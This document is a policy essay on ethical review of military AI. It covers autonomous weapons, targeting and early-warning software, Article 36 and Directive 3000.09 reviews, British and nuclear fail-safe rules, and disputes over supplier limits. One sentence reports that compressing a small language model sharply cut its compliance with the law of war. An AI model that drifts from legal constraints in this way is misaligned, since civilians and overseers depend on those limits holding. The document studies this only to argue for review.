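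Operators may also be unable to stop an accurate weapon. Leveringhaus worries about an autonomous submarine that its operators cannot reach when a war ends. It might correctly identify an enemy ship but sink it a week after the peace. Even if every argument for accurate weapons is right, an army still needs a way to recall them.

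## Why require ethical review before operational use?

A rule about how an army may use a weapon protects nobody unless someone checks beforehand that the army can follow it. An *ethical review* would do this by examining the moral choices built into a system and its procedures before use, including choices that the law leaves open. The argument for requiring one runs as follows:

1. Mistakes by autonomous weapons and early-warning systems can kill many people, and nobody can undo them.
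2. People can rarely think through the moral questions while the system is running.
3. Engineers, officers and officials have already answered many of those questions, in thresholds, target profiles and procedures.
4. Other people can examine those answers before the system goes into use.
5. If people can examine a grave choice beforehand but not when it takes effect, they should examine it beforehand.
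6. Armed forces should therefore review these systems before using them.

### Do the premises hold?

The harm from a weapon's mistake depends partly on how soon someone can stop it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it. A Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so it would fire 750 if its crew took ten seconds to notice that it was shooting at the wrong aircraft. A false missile warning harms nobody directly, and people have so far caught such warnings in time, but nobody can undo a launch made in response to one. A false alarm might only send people to shelters for an unpleasant hour, but it could start a nuclear war if the country plans to launch on warning.

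The lack of time to deliberate is clearest with a ship's gun or a weapon that has lost contact with its operators. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. But an officer who launches a Harpy may have had all morning to think about it, and only lacks the chance to consider each radar it finds. A president with two minutes of confirmed warning has much less time to think. Lack of time is least convincing as a reason to review target-recommending programs, because the rush often comes from the number of targets that commanders want to attack. Reviewers of such a program should ask whether it needs to work so fast. Schwarz, in *On the new demise of ethics*, calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". If she is right, a review is only a partial substitute for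 thinking about the people who are actually there.

People may not have made all the moral choices in advance. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a simulated weapon that scores a possible attack on proportionality and on protecting its own side's forces, then uses weights to trade one against the other. Those weights are a moral choice, but in this design the weapon could derive them itself by running many scenarios, so reviewers would have to examine the method and the scenarios instead. Some choices also come from people who were not thinking about war. Many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, often without their makers' knowledge, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). In a warning network, officials set the thresholds,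 the rules for conference calls and the list of responses, but a president still makes the final decision. Reviewers can examine what the president will see and how soon, but they cannot examine that decision in advance.

Testers cannot check every situation before a weapon is used. Scharre argues that a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in too many ways to test them all. In *Missile Defense*, Chaplain (2020) told Congress that flight tests cannot fully assess the American missile-defence network, which includes early-warning radars, because the network is large and complex and the tests must be safe. Testers rely heavily on simulations, and if intelligence experts don't validate the simulated enemy missiles, flaws in those missiles may go unnoticed. The agency in charge carried out only 37% of its planned tests on schedule between 2010 and 2019.

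Examining a choice is easier than predicting all its results. Without launching a Harpy, a reviewer can read its target profile, see that it contains nothing about people near the radar, and ask who accepted that omission. The argument for review therefore holds for both weapons and warning systems. It gives a strong reason for review, but the drawbacks of review could still outweigh it.

### Copies, records and costs

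If 1,000 gunners each have an independent 1% chance of misreading an unusual scene, about ten will get it wrong. If 1,000 automatic guns share software that has a 1% chance of misclassifying the scene, the average is still ten mistakes, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. Scharre warns that such a shared failure could turn large numbers of weapons on their own side. Sharing software also makes review more worthwhile, because engineers can correct all 1,000 guns once someone finds the flaw. A country has only one missile-warning network, but several command posts may depend on the same software, so one fault can mislead them all.

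A review also creates a record of who accepted which risk. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, describes software that some American units in Iraq used to choose the safest routes for convoys. Convoys had stopped using one route because it was so dangerous. It therefore had no recent attacks, and the program began to rate it as one of the safer routes. A convoy took it, and American soldiers died in an attack. A reviewer might have caught the flaw by asking whether the program compared the number of attacks with the number of convoys, and the record would have shown who accepted the answer. Pfaff wants designers, buyers, manufacturers and commanders to share responsibility. The record has to state what each of them is responsible for, because nobody may be answerable if 20 people just sign the same form.

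Changes are usually cheaper before deployment. In 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the military to deploy a first set of missile defences by 2004, so engineers designed, tested and built the interceptors at the same time. When a flight test exposed a design problem in 2010, the program had already received 12 of 23 interceptors, according to *Advice From a Missile Defense Sleuth* (Chaplain, 2021). The cost of fixing and flight-testing the weapon rose from $236 million to nearly $2 billion. The problem also delayed delivery to the troops, according to an official audit quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

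Those were engineering faults, and some moral choices are much easier to change. A new threshold may take one line of code. But if a weapon's only sensor detects radar transmissions, changing the software late in development won't enable it to detect people. *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* therefore calls for precautions and rigorous testing early in the design, followed by corrections as soldiers train with the system.

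### When delay costs lives

People can die while a useful system waits for approval. Pfaff argues that states owe their soldiers every advantage at the least possible risk, so restrictions on military AI that put soldiers in more danger are also a moral failure. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues argue in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023) that the debate has focused too much on lethal autonomous weapons and that AI's opportunities to improve military decisions "cannot be ignored".

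On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's investigative agency, traced the failure to a small error in how the computer handled time. The error grew as the system ran, shifting the area the radar searched by 7 metres after one hour and 687 metres after 100. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and holding each change for a month's review could have led to many more deaths.

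However, the same case also supports review. Engineers had designed the Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft and cruise missiles. The Army ran it for days against missiles flying more than twice as fast. On 11 February, Israeli data showed that the radar's search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, and the Patriot would no longer be able to track a Scud. Army officials did not calculate this limit from the data, and they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long.

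Restarting the system reset the clock and took at most 90 seconds. Three evenly spaced restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 20% and taken at most four and a half minutes in total. A reviewer who asked how long the Patriot could run safely might have saved 28 people without delaying any update. Reviewers can often reduce the risk from other systems without delay too, by approving immediate use with a limit or a workaround. But the right question is easier to see in hindsight, and reviewers in the middle of a war might not have asked it. Some flaws also have no workaround.

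### Will rivals wait?

In January 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in which it judged that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend (Department of War, 2026). The department wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. It also ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

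*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, similarly warns that hesitation may become a strategic liability. The worry is reasonable, because an enemy's drones could destroy a unit while its own defences are still under review.

One reply is that each side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Haste can also fail to produce a usable weapon. In 2017, the Pentagon's missile-defence agency responded to North Korea's progress by speeding up work on a new interceptor and reducing its flight tests. According to Chaplain, the Pentagon cancelled the program two years later, after the agency had spent $1.2 billion.

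Rushing doesn't always backfire, though. Chaplain accepts that the rush of 2002 quickly put a limited defence in place. The reply will do little to reassure a government whose rival really is ahead and is skipping tests without serious accidents.

The new board can waive only requirements that are not set by statute, so an American ethical review would be more secure if Congress required it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also calls for a legal minimum, but for human involvement rather than ethical review.

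### Is the law enough?

Countries already have a duty to check that new weapons are lawful, and the rules behind that check have moral content. DKI APCSS considers much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced, because the dilemmas the technology raises are not wholly new. If so, existing legal reviewers should be able to handle them, and a separate ethics panel would mostly repeat their work.

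But two weapons with very different thresholds might both pass a legal check, since the law doesn't specify a number. Schwarz adds that neither humanitarian law nor the principles of just war were meant to be a checklist. This is a good reason for review to cover more than legal questions, but a weak reason to create a second panel, because military lawyers could work with engineers and ethicists to answer the extra questions in a single review.

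Any review that goes beyond the law needs another standard, and people disagree about what it should be. Pfaff gives great weight to a state's duty to its own soldiers, while Schwarz doubts that anyone can decide from numbers alone how many innocent people an army may kill for a military goal. A review panel's verdict might therefore depend on who its members are.

Without a panel, though, somebody still chooses the threshold, perhaps an engineer whom nobody asks to explain it. People with different moral theories can also agree about many faults, such as the convoy software's failure to count convoys. Reviewers can also ask for consistency. If the settings for one ship's gun weight a wrongful attack as a tenth as bad as a missed threat, and those on a similar ship weight them equally, somebody should be able to explain why. When people disagree about the values themselves, a review can only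 make the disagreement explicit, and an official still has to decide. A military that chooses its own reviewers may also choose people who share its views.

### Software that changes after approval

Suppose a review takes 90 days and a company releases a new model every 60 days. By the time reviewers approve one model, its successor is already a month old. An army would always have to choose between an older model that has been reviewed and the latest one, whose review isn't finished.

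Reviewers can avoid some full reviews after software updates by approving limits that stay the same when the software changes, such as where a weapon may operate, what it may attack and who can stop it. They can repeat a standard set of tests after each update and save a full review for changes to a threshold, a target profile or the system's job. The system's job deserves particular attention because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, militaries are using modern AI in a wider range of operations than earlier autonomous systems.

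This approach works best for software whose parts engineers can understand separately. In a trained model, a change that looks minor may have large effects. For example, compressing one small language model sharply reduced its compliance with the law of war. A short set of standard tests could miss such an effect if it appeared only in unusual situations.

### "Paper safety"

A careless review may be worse than none. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A year or two earlier, the Ministry of Defence had paid for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2013), a judge who had led the official inquiry, wrote in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity &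 Safety* that this produced a large amount of paperwork that missed obvious risks. He called the wider problem "paper safety". According to the inquiry's report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

An ethical review could fail in the same way. Schwarz warns that process is coming to matter more than substance in military ethics. Officials could then answer any objection to a weapon by citing its approval, even if the weapon should not exist.

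The inquiry found, however, that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", keep them short and make regulators independent of the people they regulate. The same rules would suit an ethical review. A panel that has approved everything for ten years deserves little trust, so the review should also publish how often it rejects or restricts a system, as far as secrecy allows.

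Better procedures won't satisfy people who think a whole class of weapons is wrong. Asaro, for example, holds that a person must judge every lethal attack. He could reasonably fear that a respected review of autonomous weapons would make a ban less likely. Reviewers could partly answer him if they had the power to reject a weapon outright, but not if the government had told them to assume autonomous attacks were acceptable.

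### How long should a review take?

The right amount of delay depends on what the army loses by waiting. Let *s* be the number of lives that a system would save per day, compared with what the army uses now. Let *q* be the chance that it has a serious flaw, *f* the chance that reviewers would find and fix it, and *H* the number of deaths it would otherwise cause before someone corrected it. A delay of *d* days costs *sd* lives, and the review saves *qfH* lives on average. Waiting is worthwhile if

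*sd* < *qfH*

so the longest worthwhile delay is *qfH*/*s* days.

Suppose that a base is under daily rocket attack, and a new defensive system would save two lives a day. Its worst likely error is to shoot down a transport plane carrying 40 people, mistaking it for a rocket, after which the crew would switch it off. Now suppose that an army wants a program that recommends 100 targets a day. The army already has a slower way of choosing targets, so the program would save only one life every ten days. A flaw might cause two wrong recommendations a day, each killing three civilians, and go unnoticed for 50 days, resulting in 2 × 3 × 50 = 300 deaths.

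| | Rocket defence | Targeting program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per day (*s*) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a serious flaw (*q*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that reviewers find and fix it (*f*) | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths if they don't (*H*) | 40 | 300 |
| Longest worthwhile delay | 1 day | 150 days |

Reviewers of the rocket defence should use their one day to check for the worst dangers, such as nearby air routes or a crew that cannot stop the system quickly, and finish the review while the system is in use. The targeting program can wait five months for a full review.

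The longest worthwhile delay depends on how many lives a system would save each day, not on whether it is defensive or offensive. In peacetime, the rocket defence would save nobody, so nobody would die because of a long review. If the army were losing a war and the targeting program would save five lives a day, the longest worthwhile delay would fall to three days. The limit also depends on how quickly people can discover and correct a mistake. If the army checked the results of its strikes and found the flaw in 25 days instead of 50, *H* would fall to 150 and the longest delay to 75 days.

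These figures are invented, and real reviewers would have to guess at most of them. The formula also treats *f* as fixed, although a longer review should find more flaws. And it counts every life equally, a moral choice that someone who puts a state's own soldiers first might reject.

For new software in a nuclear warning network, the case for waiting for a review is usually much stronger. The old network keeps running during the review, so the review only delays the improvement the software would bring. If a flaw could lead to a war that killed 10 million people, a review with even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that war would save ten lives on average. The exception is an update that corrects a dangerous fault in the existing network, because a long review could leave the fault in place when the next false alarm comes.

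## Which reviews are already required, and what do they leave out?

Most countries have already promised to check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it, by joining Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the treaty requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This check is called a *weapons review*. Because the duty covers "some" circumstances, reviewers can approve a weapon with limits. They might find a Harpy lawful against radars in open desert but not against one on the roof of an apartment block.

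Article 36 lets each state decide how to review a weapon and does not require states to publish the results. One government might have engineers test the weapon and report to a panel of lawyers, while another might have a single lawyer read the manufacturer's brochure.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, although the US military has had its own legal review policy since 1974. Only about 20 states have publicly described a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons in secret, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

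The software inside a ship's gun is part of the weapon, so a review has to cover it. It's less clear whether a review has to cover a program that only recommends targets. If an army decides whom to attack by working through the program's list, the program is arguably part of its "method of warfare". But maps and intelligence files also help armies choose targets, and states don't normally review those as weapons. The comparison with a map seems weak for a program like Lavender, which reportedly scored individual people, but Article 36 doesn't settle whether such a program needs review.

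A radar that reports an attack is even further from being a weapon. A policy of launching missiles when it reports one might count as a method of warfare. But Britain and France declared when they joined the protocol that its new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons, so in practice Article 36 hardly applies to early warning.

It also covers only legal questions. The protocol does include the old Martens clause, under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon could fail a review on those grounds alone. Even if one could, public conscience would be hard to apply, given the mixed answers in the nine-country survey of 2026.

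### Which American weapons need senior approval?

The most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons are American. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing and a legal review for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Some also need approval from three senior officials. To find out which, an official can work through five questions:

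1. Does the directive apply? It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system.
2. Does an operator select the particular targets? If so, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need senior approval. One formation of enemy tanks counts as a particular target, but a model of tank does not.
3. Does the weapon, under an operator's supervision, attack only equipment in order to defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed unmanned one? If so, it is exempt. For bases and crewed vehicles, this covers only sudden or massed attacks.
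4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment? This is also exempt.
5. Have senior officials already approved it, with no substantial change since? If not, it needs their review.

If the weapons described earlier were all new American ones, the likely results would be:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on automatic | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship |
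| Patriot battery on automatic, defending a base | No | Supervised defence of a base |
| Drone that follows a vehicle marked by its pilot | No | The operator selected the target |
| Drone that looks for a new target after losing its link | Yes | The drone selects the target |
| Harpy | Yes | It attacks a class of target, not a particular radar |

The exemption for defence makes sense because crews may have only seconds to respond, but it covers weapons like the Patriot, which killed three allied airmen in 2003. The Patriot's targets include crewed aircraft, and the directive's word "materiel", meaning military equipment, doesn't clearly exclude them. An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review, and officials must record why it is exempt, both before development and before use. But senior people outside the program don't have to meet and accept the risk.

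### What the senior officials check

The review happens twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. All three officials in each review must approve, and a working group of lawyers, testers and military planners supports them.

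| Subject | Before development | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Tests of the weapon, its controls and its training have shown this |
| Time and place | The weapon keeps within the commander's limits, or else stops or asks for instructions | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and plan of use account for risks to them | No separate item |
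| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is watching for changes in conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | The tests are done, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

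This list is demanding, and several items would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, such as controls that clearly show what the system will do next and training on its limits. Oddly, the risk to bystanders is a separate item only at the earlier stage, before anyone has seen how the finished weapon behaves. Reviewers could still raise it later under the legal review or the tests for unintended attacks.

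The directive also leaves the main moral choices open. Officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no number or method for deciding what is acceptable. They must check that the design accounts for risks to bystanders "consistent with commander and operator intent". A weapon that accurately carried out an order to accept 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter would meet that standard, and only the legal review or the rules of engagement could stop it.

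The five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 go somewhat further than the law. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Among other things, this means the department will try to reduce unintended bias and people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A reviewer could use the principles to reject skewed training data or a model nobody can audit, but not to decide how much a missed threat matters compared with a wrongful attack.

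A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Small changes can add up. Suppose each software update changes how a weapon classifies a random 2% of objects. No single update looks substantial, but 20 of them will change the classification of about 33% of objects at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰). The accumulated change can trigger a new review if someone compares each new version with the approved one and not just with the previous one.

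The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. But a waiver would not remove the duties to test a weapon and review its legality, because those also appear elsewhere in the directive.

### A review with no known cases

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. People often mistake the directive for a ban, and Lawfare found the same misunderstanding inside the Defense Department.

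The Pentagon created the senior review in 2012. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service wrote that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and Lawfare later found no evidence that this had changed. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

The review may have no published cases because developers kept their weapons semi-autonomous or within the exemptions. Some may have avoided autonomy because they thought it was banned or because the process was unclear. Reviews may also have taken place in secret. If the cause was confusion, the 2023 revision should have helped, since it added a flowchart and a working group to advise developers. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought the revision had made a vague process usable without imposing major new limits. But without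 published cases, the review's record provides no evidence that it can stop a bad weapon.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The update was due on 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published it, so the 2023 text remained the latest public version.

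Other orders have meanwhile pushed for speed. Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy and not statute, the Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive parts of it without using the directive's own procedure. In November, Hegseth issued guidance to reform the slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. These are among the safer weapons to approve quickly, because many would be exempt from senior review anyway and their targets have nobody on board, though they can still hit a crewed aircraft by mistake.

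Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots throughout the armed forces. When he announced it in September, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

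The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly. The mission statement doesn't mention testing or review, but it doesn't need to, because Directive 3000.09 applies to the whole department. A single command could make review easier by replacing scattered programs with a few shared designs. The danger is that the people responsible for fielding weapons quickly will also decide which changes are "substantial" enough to need another review.

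In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected their targets, and would set up a database of failures and near misses. The database would be especially useful because reviewers now have few real error rates to work with.

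The Senate draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, although the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A House version gave the Pentagon more freedom, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law. The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it was not trying to slow them down.

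### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 covers a program that ranks targets if it is built into a weapon, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes finding and prioritising targets for an operator. It is much less clear that the directive covers a separate program, such as Maven, that sends targets to many different weapons. Officials can treat such software as "not a weapon system" and leave it outside the directive.

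CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that this misses where the decision is made. In Ukraine, software called Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and civilians and tracks hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS expects programs like this to assign targets and order attacks without a person. It wants the directive to define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and attack targets by itself, including software that commands other machines. CSIS does not aim to slow such systems down, and it warns that Russia is learning from weapons it already uses while the United States deliberates.

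Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants an update and calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. But even the CSIS definition would leave out a program that sends every recommendation to a person for approval. It would not have covered Maven when planners approved the strike on the school in Minab. To cover that case, the Pentagon would have to base the requirement for review on a program's influence on who is attacked, rather than on the absence of a human. This would bring in a lot of ordinary intelligence software, so the Pentagon would need a way to separate programs that rank targets from those that store photographs.

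### Britain starts from the technology

Britain carries out Article 36 reviews and has a separate set of rules for AI, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. These rules apply to AI throughout the ministry's work, so they cover a program that recommends targets even if it isn't classed as a weapon.

JSP 936 makes ethical risk part of project management. Each main defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks, update the assessment while the system is in use, and refer the most serious risks to higher levels for a decision. They work from five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. Human-centricity includes effects on people outside the armed forces, even those the military targets.

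The British rules come closer to an ethical review than anything in Directive 3000.09. They give a team an official reason to ask, for example, whether a lawful target list is being used too fast. But they leave much to the judgement of the people running the project, and the ministry checks its own work. It can also override an ethical concern if a senior person accepts the risk.

Tying the rules to AI creates a different gap. A gun that fires at anything above a certain speed contains a moral choice but perhaps no AI, depending on how broadly officials use the term. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 involved no AI. The British approach might therefore miss a simple autonomous weapon that the American approach would cover. It would, however, cover a program that recommends targets, which the American approach might miss. A country could close both gaps by reviewing any system, whatever its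 technology, that affects who is attacked or whether a leader believes an attack is coming.

### Nuclear fail-safe reviews

The closest thing to an ethical review for nuclear weapons is a fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) describes it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

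Unlike a weapons review, a fail-safe review can follow a false alarm from a sensor to the president. Before November 1979, reviewers could have asked why a test program was able to reach the live display, and before June 1980, why NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending to everyone else. Because the reviews are periodic, they can also catch problems that develop after a system enters service.

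The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed country to extend these reviews to AI. It argues that AI could affect a nuclear decision without being part of the launch system. For example, a program might misinterpret intelligence about an enemy's intentions and make a president more likely to believe a false warning. A promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't help much if that person relies on an AI-generated assessment or has no time to question it.

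Earlier reviewers could also assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The group thinks AI may have undermined both assumptions. Unlike a computer with a bad chip, a trained model may give a wrong answer without having a broken part that an engineer can find and replace. Few people are well placed to look for such errors, because developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A useful review team would need people from both groups.

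One country's review leaves its people exposed to another country's mistakes. Suppose that two rivals each have a 1% chance per decade of launching because of a false alarm. The chance that at least one will do so is about 2%. If one country halves its own risk, the combined chance falls only to about 1.5%. This is a good reason to encourage reviews elsewhere, but governments are unlikely to let a rival inspect their warning networks. They could more easily share methods or confirm that a review had taken place.

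Fail-safe reviews are mainly meant to prevent a launch that nobody properly intended. They are less suited to judging whether a government should plan to launch on warning at all. Reviewers might find that the network meets its safety target without addressing whether protecting missiles in silos morally justifies the risk that target allows.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no means of verification and doesn't cover AI that detects attacks or recommends a response. Its value is mostly political, since officials in both countries can cite it if a colleague proposes an automatic retaliation system, and each side has slightly less reason to fear that the other is building one.

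After President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a broader assurance, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Taken literally, it would rule out a Phalanx firing on automatic, which neither government probably meant. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means that a human must approve each attack or only switch the weapon on.

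American rules on nuclear decisions have also become less clear. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded a Biden memorandum and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from critical steps in a president's nuclear decision. The White House ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, so a similar ban may exist in secret. The Senate's draft bill would write such a ban into law for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

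### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Jurist reported that at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "international instrument". They will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

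The main positions were:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law already governs autonomous weapons.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.
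- The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and called for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a majority can't overrule the states most likely to build these weapons. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that would delay a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Both have a point, because the experts now have a text to write, but the objections that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 could also prevent a treaty in 2028.

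Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. They could then write stronger rules, but probably without the United States and Russia. Whether that would be better depends on how much a treaty can influence countries that refuse to join it.

Russia argues that existing law is enough. If so, states that make this argument must themselves apply that law before they use a weapon, as Article 36 requires. A government that opposes new rules could strengthen its case by publishing how it reviews weapons. The experts could also draft common standards for these reviews without deciding whether to ban anything. But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so even a strong protocol would probably leave out most programs that recommend targets and all early-warning networks.

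### A supplier's own limits

Companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their products. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

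By June, the government had made its position general policy. The White House memorandum orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, since it requires repeated conduct, but a supplier with firm limits on use would have good reason to worry.

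Anthropic's position had some merit as a safeguard. A company may know better than its customer how often its model fails, and refusing to sell a model for a job it can't do safely is ordinary caution. Allowing "any lawful use" also makes the law the only limit. If nobody in the government reviews the choices the law leaves open, a supplier that refuses may be the only one to raise them.

The government's objection is also serious. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a commander can't rely on a system that its maker might switch off during a battle. *Defining Autonomy* argues for government ownership of the software that directs drones, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". The objection is much stronger against a company that can disable a system in use than against one that states its limits before signing a contract, because a military that knows the limits in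 advance can buy something else.

The June memorandum also bars companies from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could delay an urgent safety fix, but it would help reviewers, because soldiers would be more likely to use the same model that testers examined.

A supplier's limits cover only the uses it thought to exclude. Anthropic's limit covered fully autonomous weapons. Its model Claude was running inside Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February, during the dispute, but the limit did not apply because a person approved the targets. The memorandum also directs agencies to buy from several suppliers, which makes it easier to replace one that refuses.

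### What each mechanism covers

| Mechanism | Weapons | Decision support | Early warning | Ethics beyond law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | All new weapons | Disputed | Hardly at all | Not clearly required |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous, with senior review for some | Clearly only if built into a weapon | No | Partly, through five AI principles |
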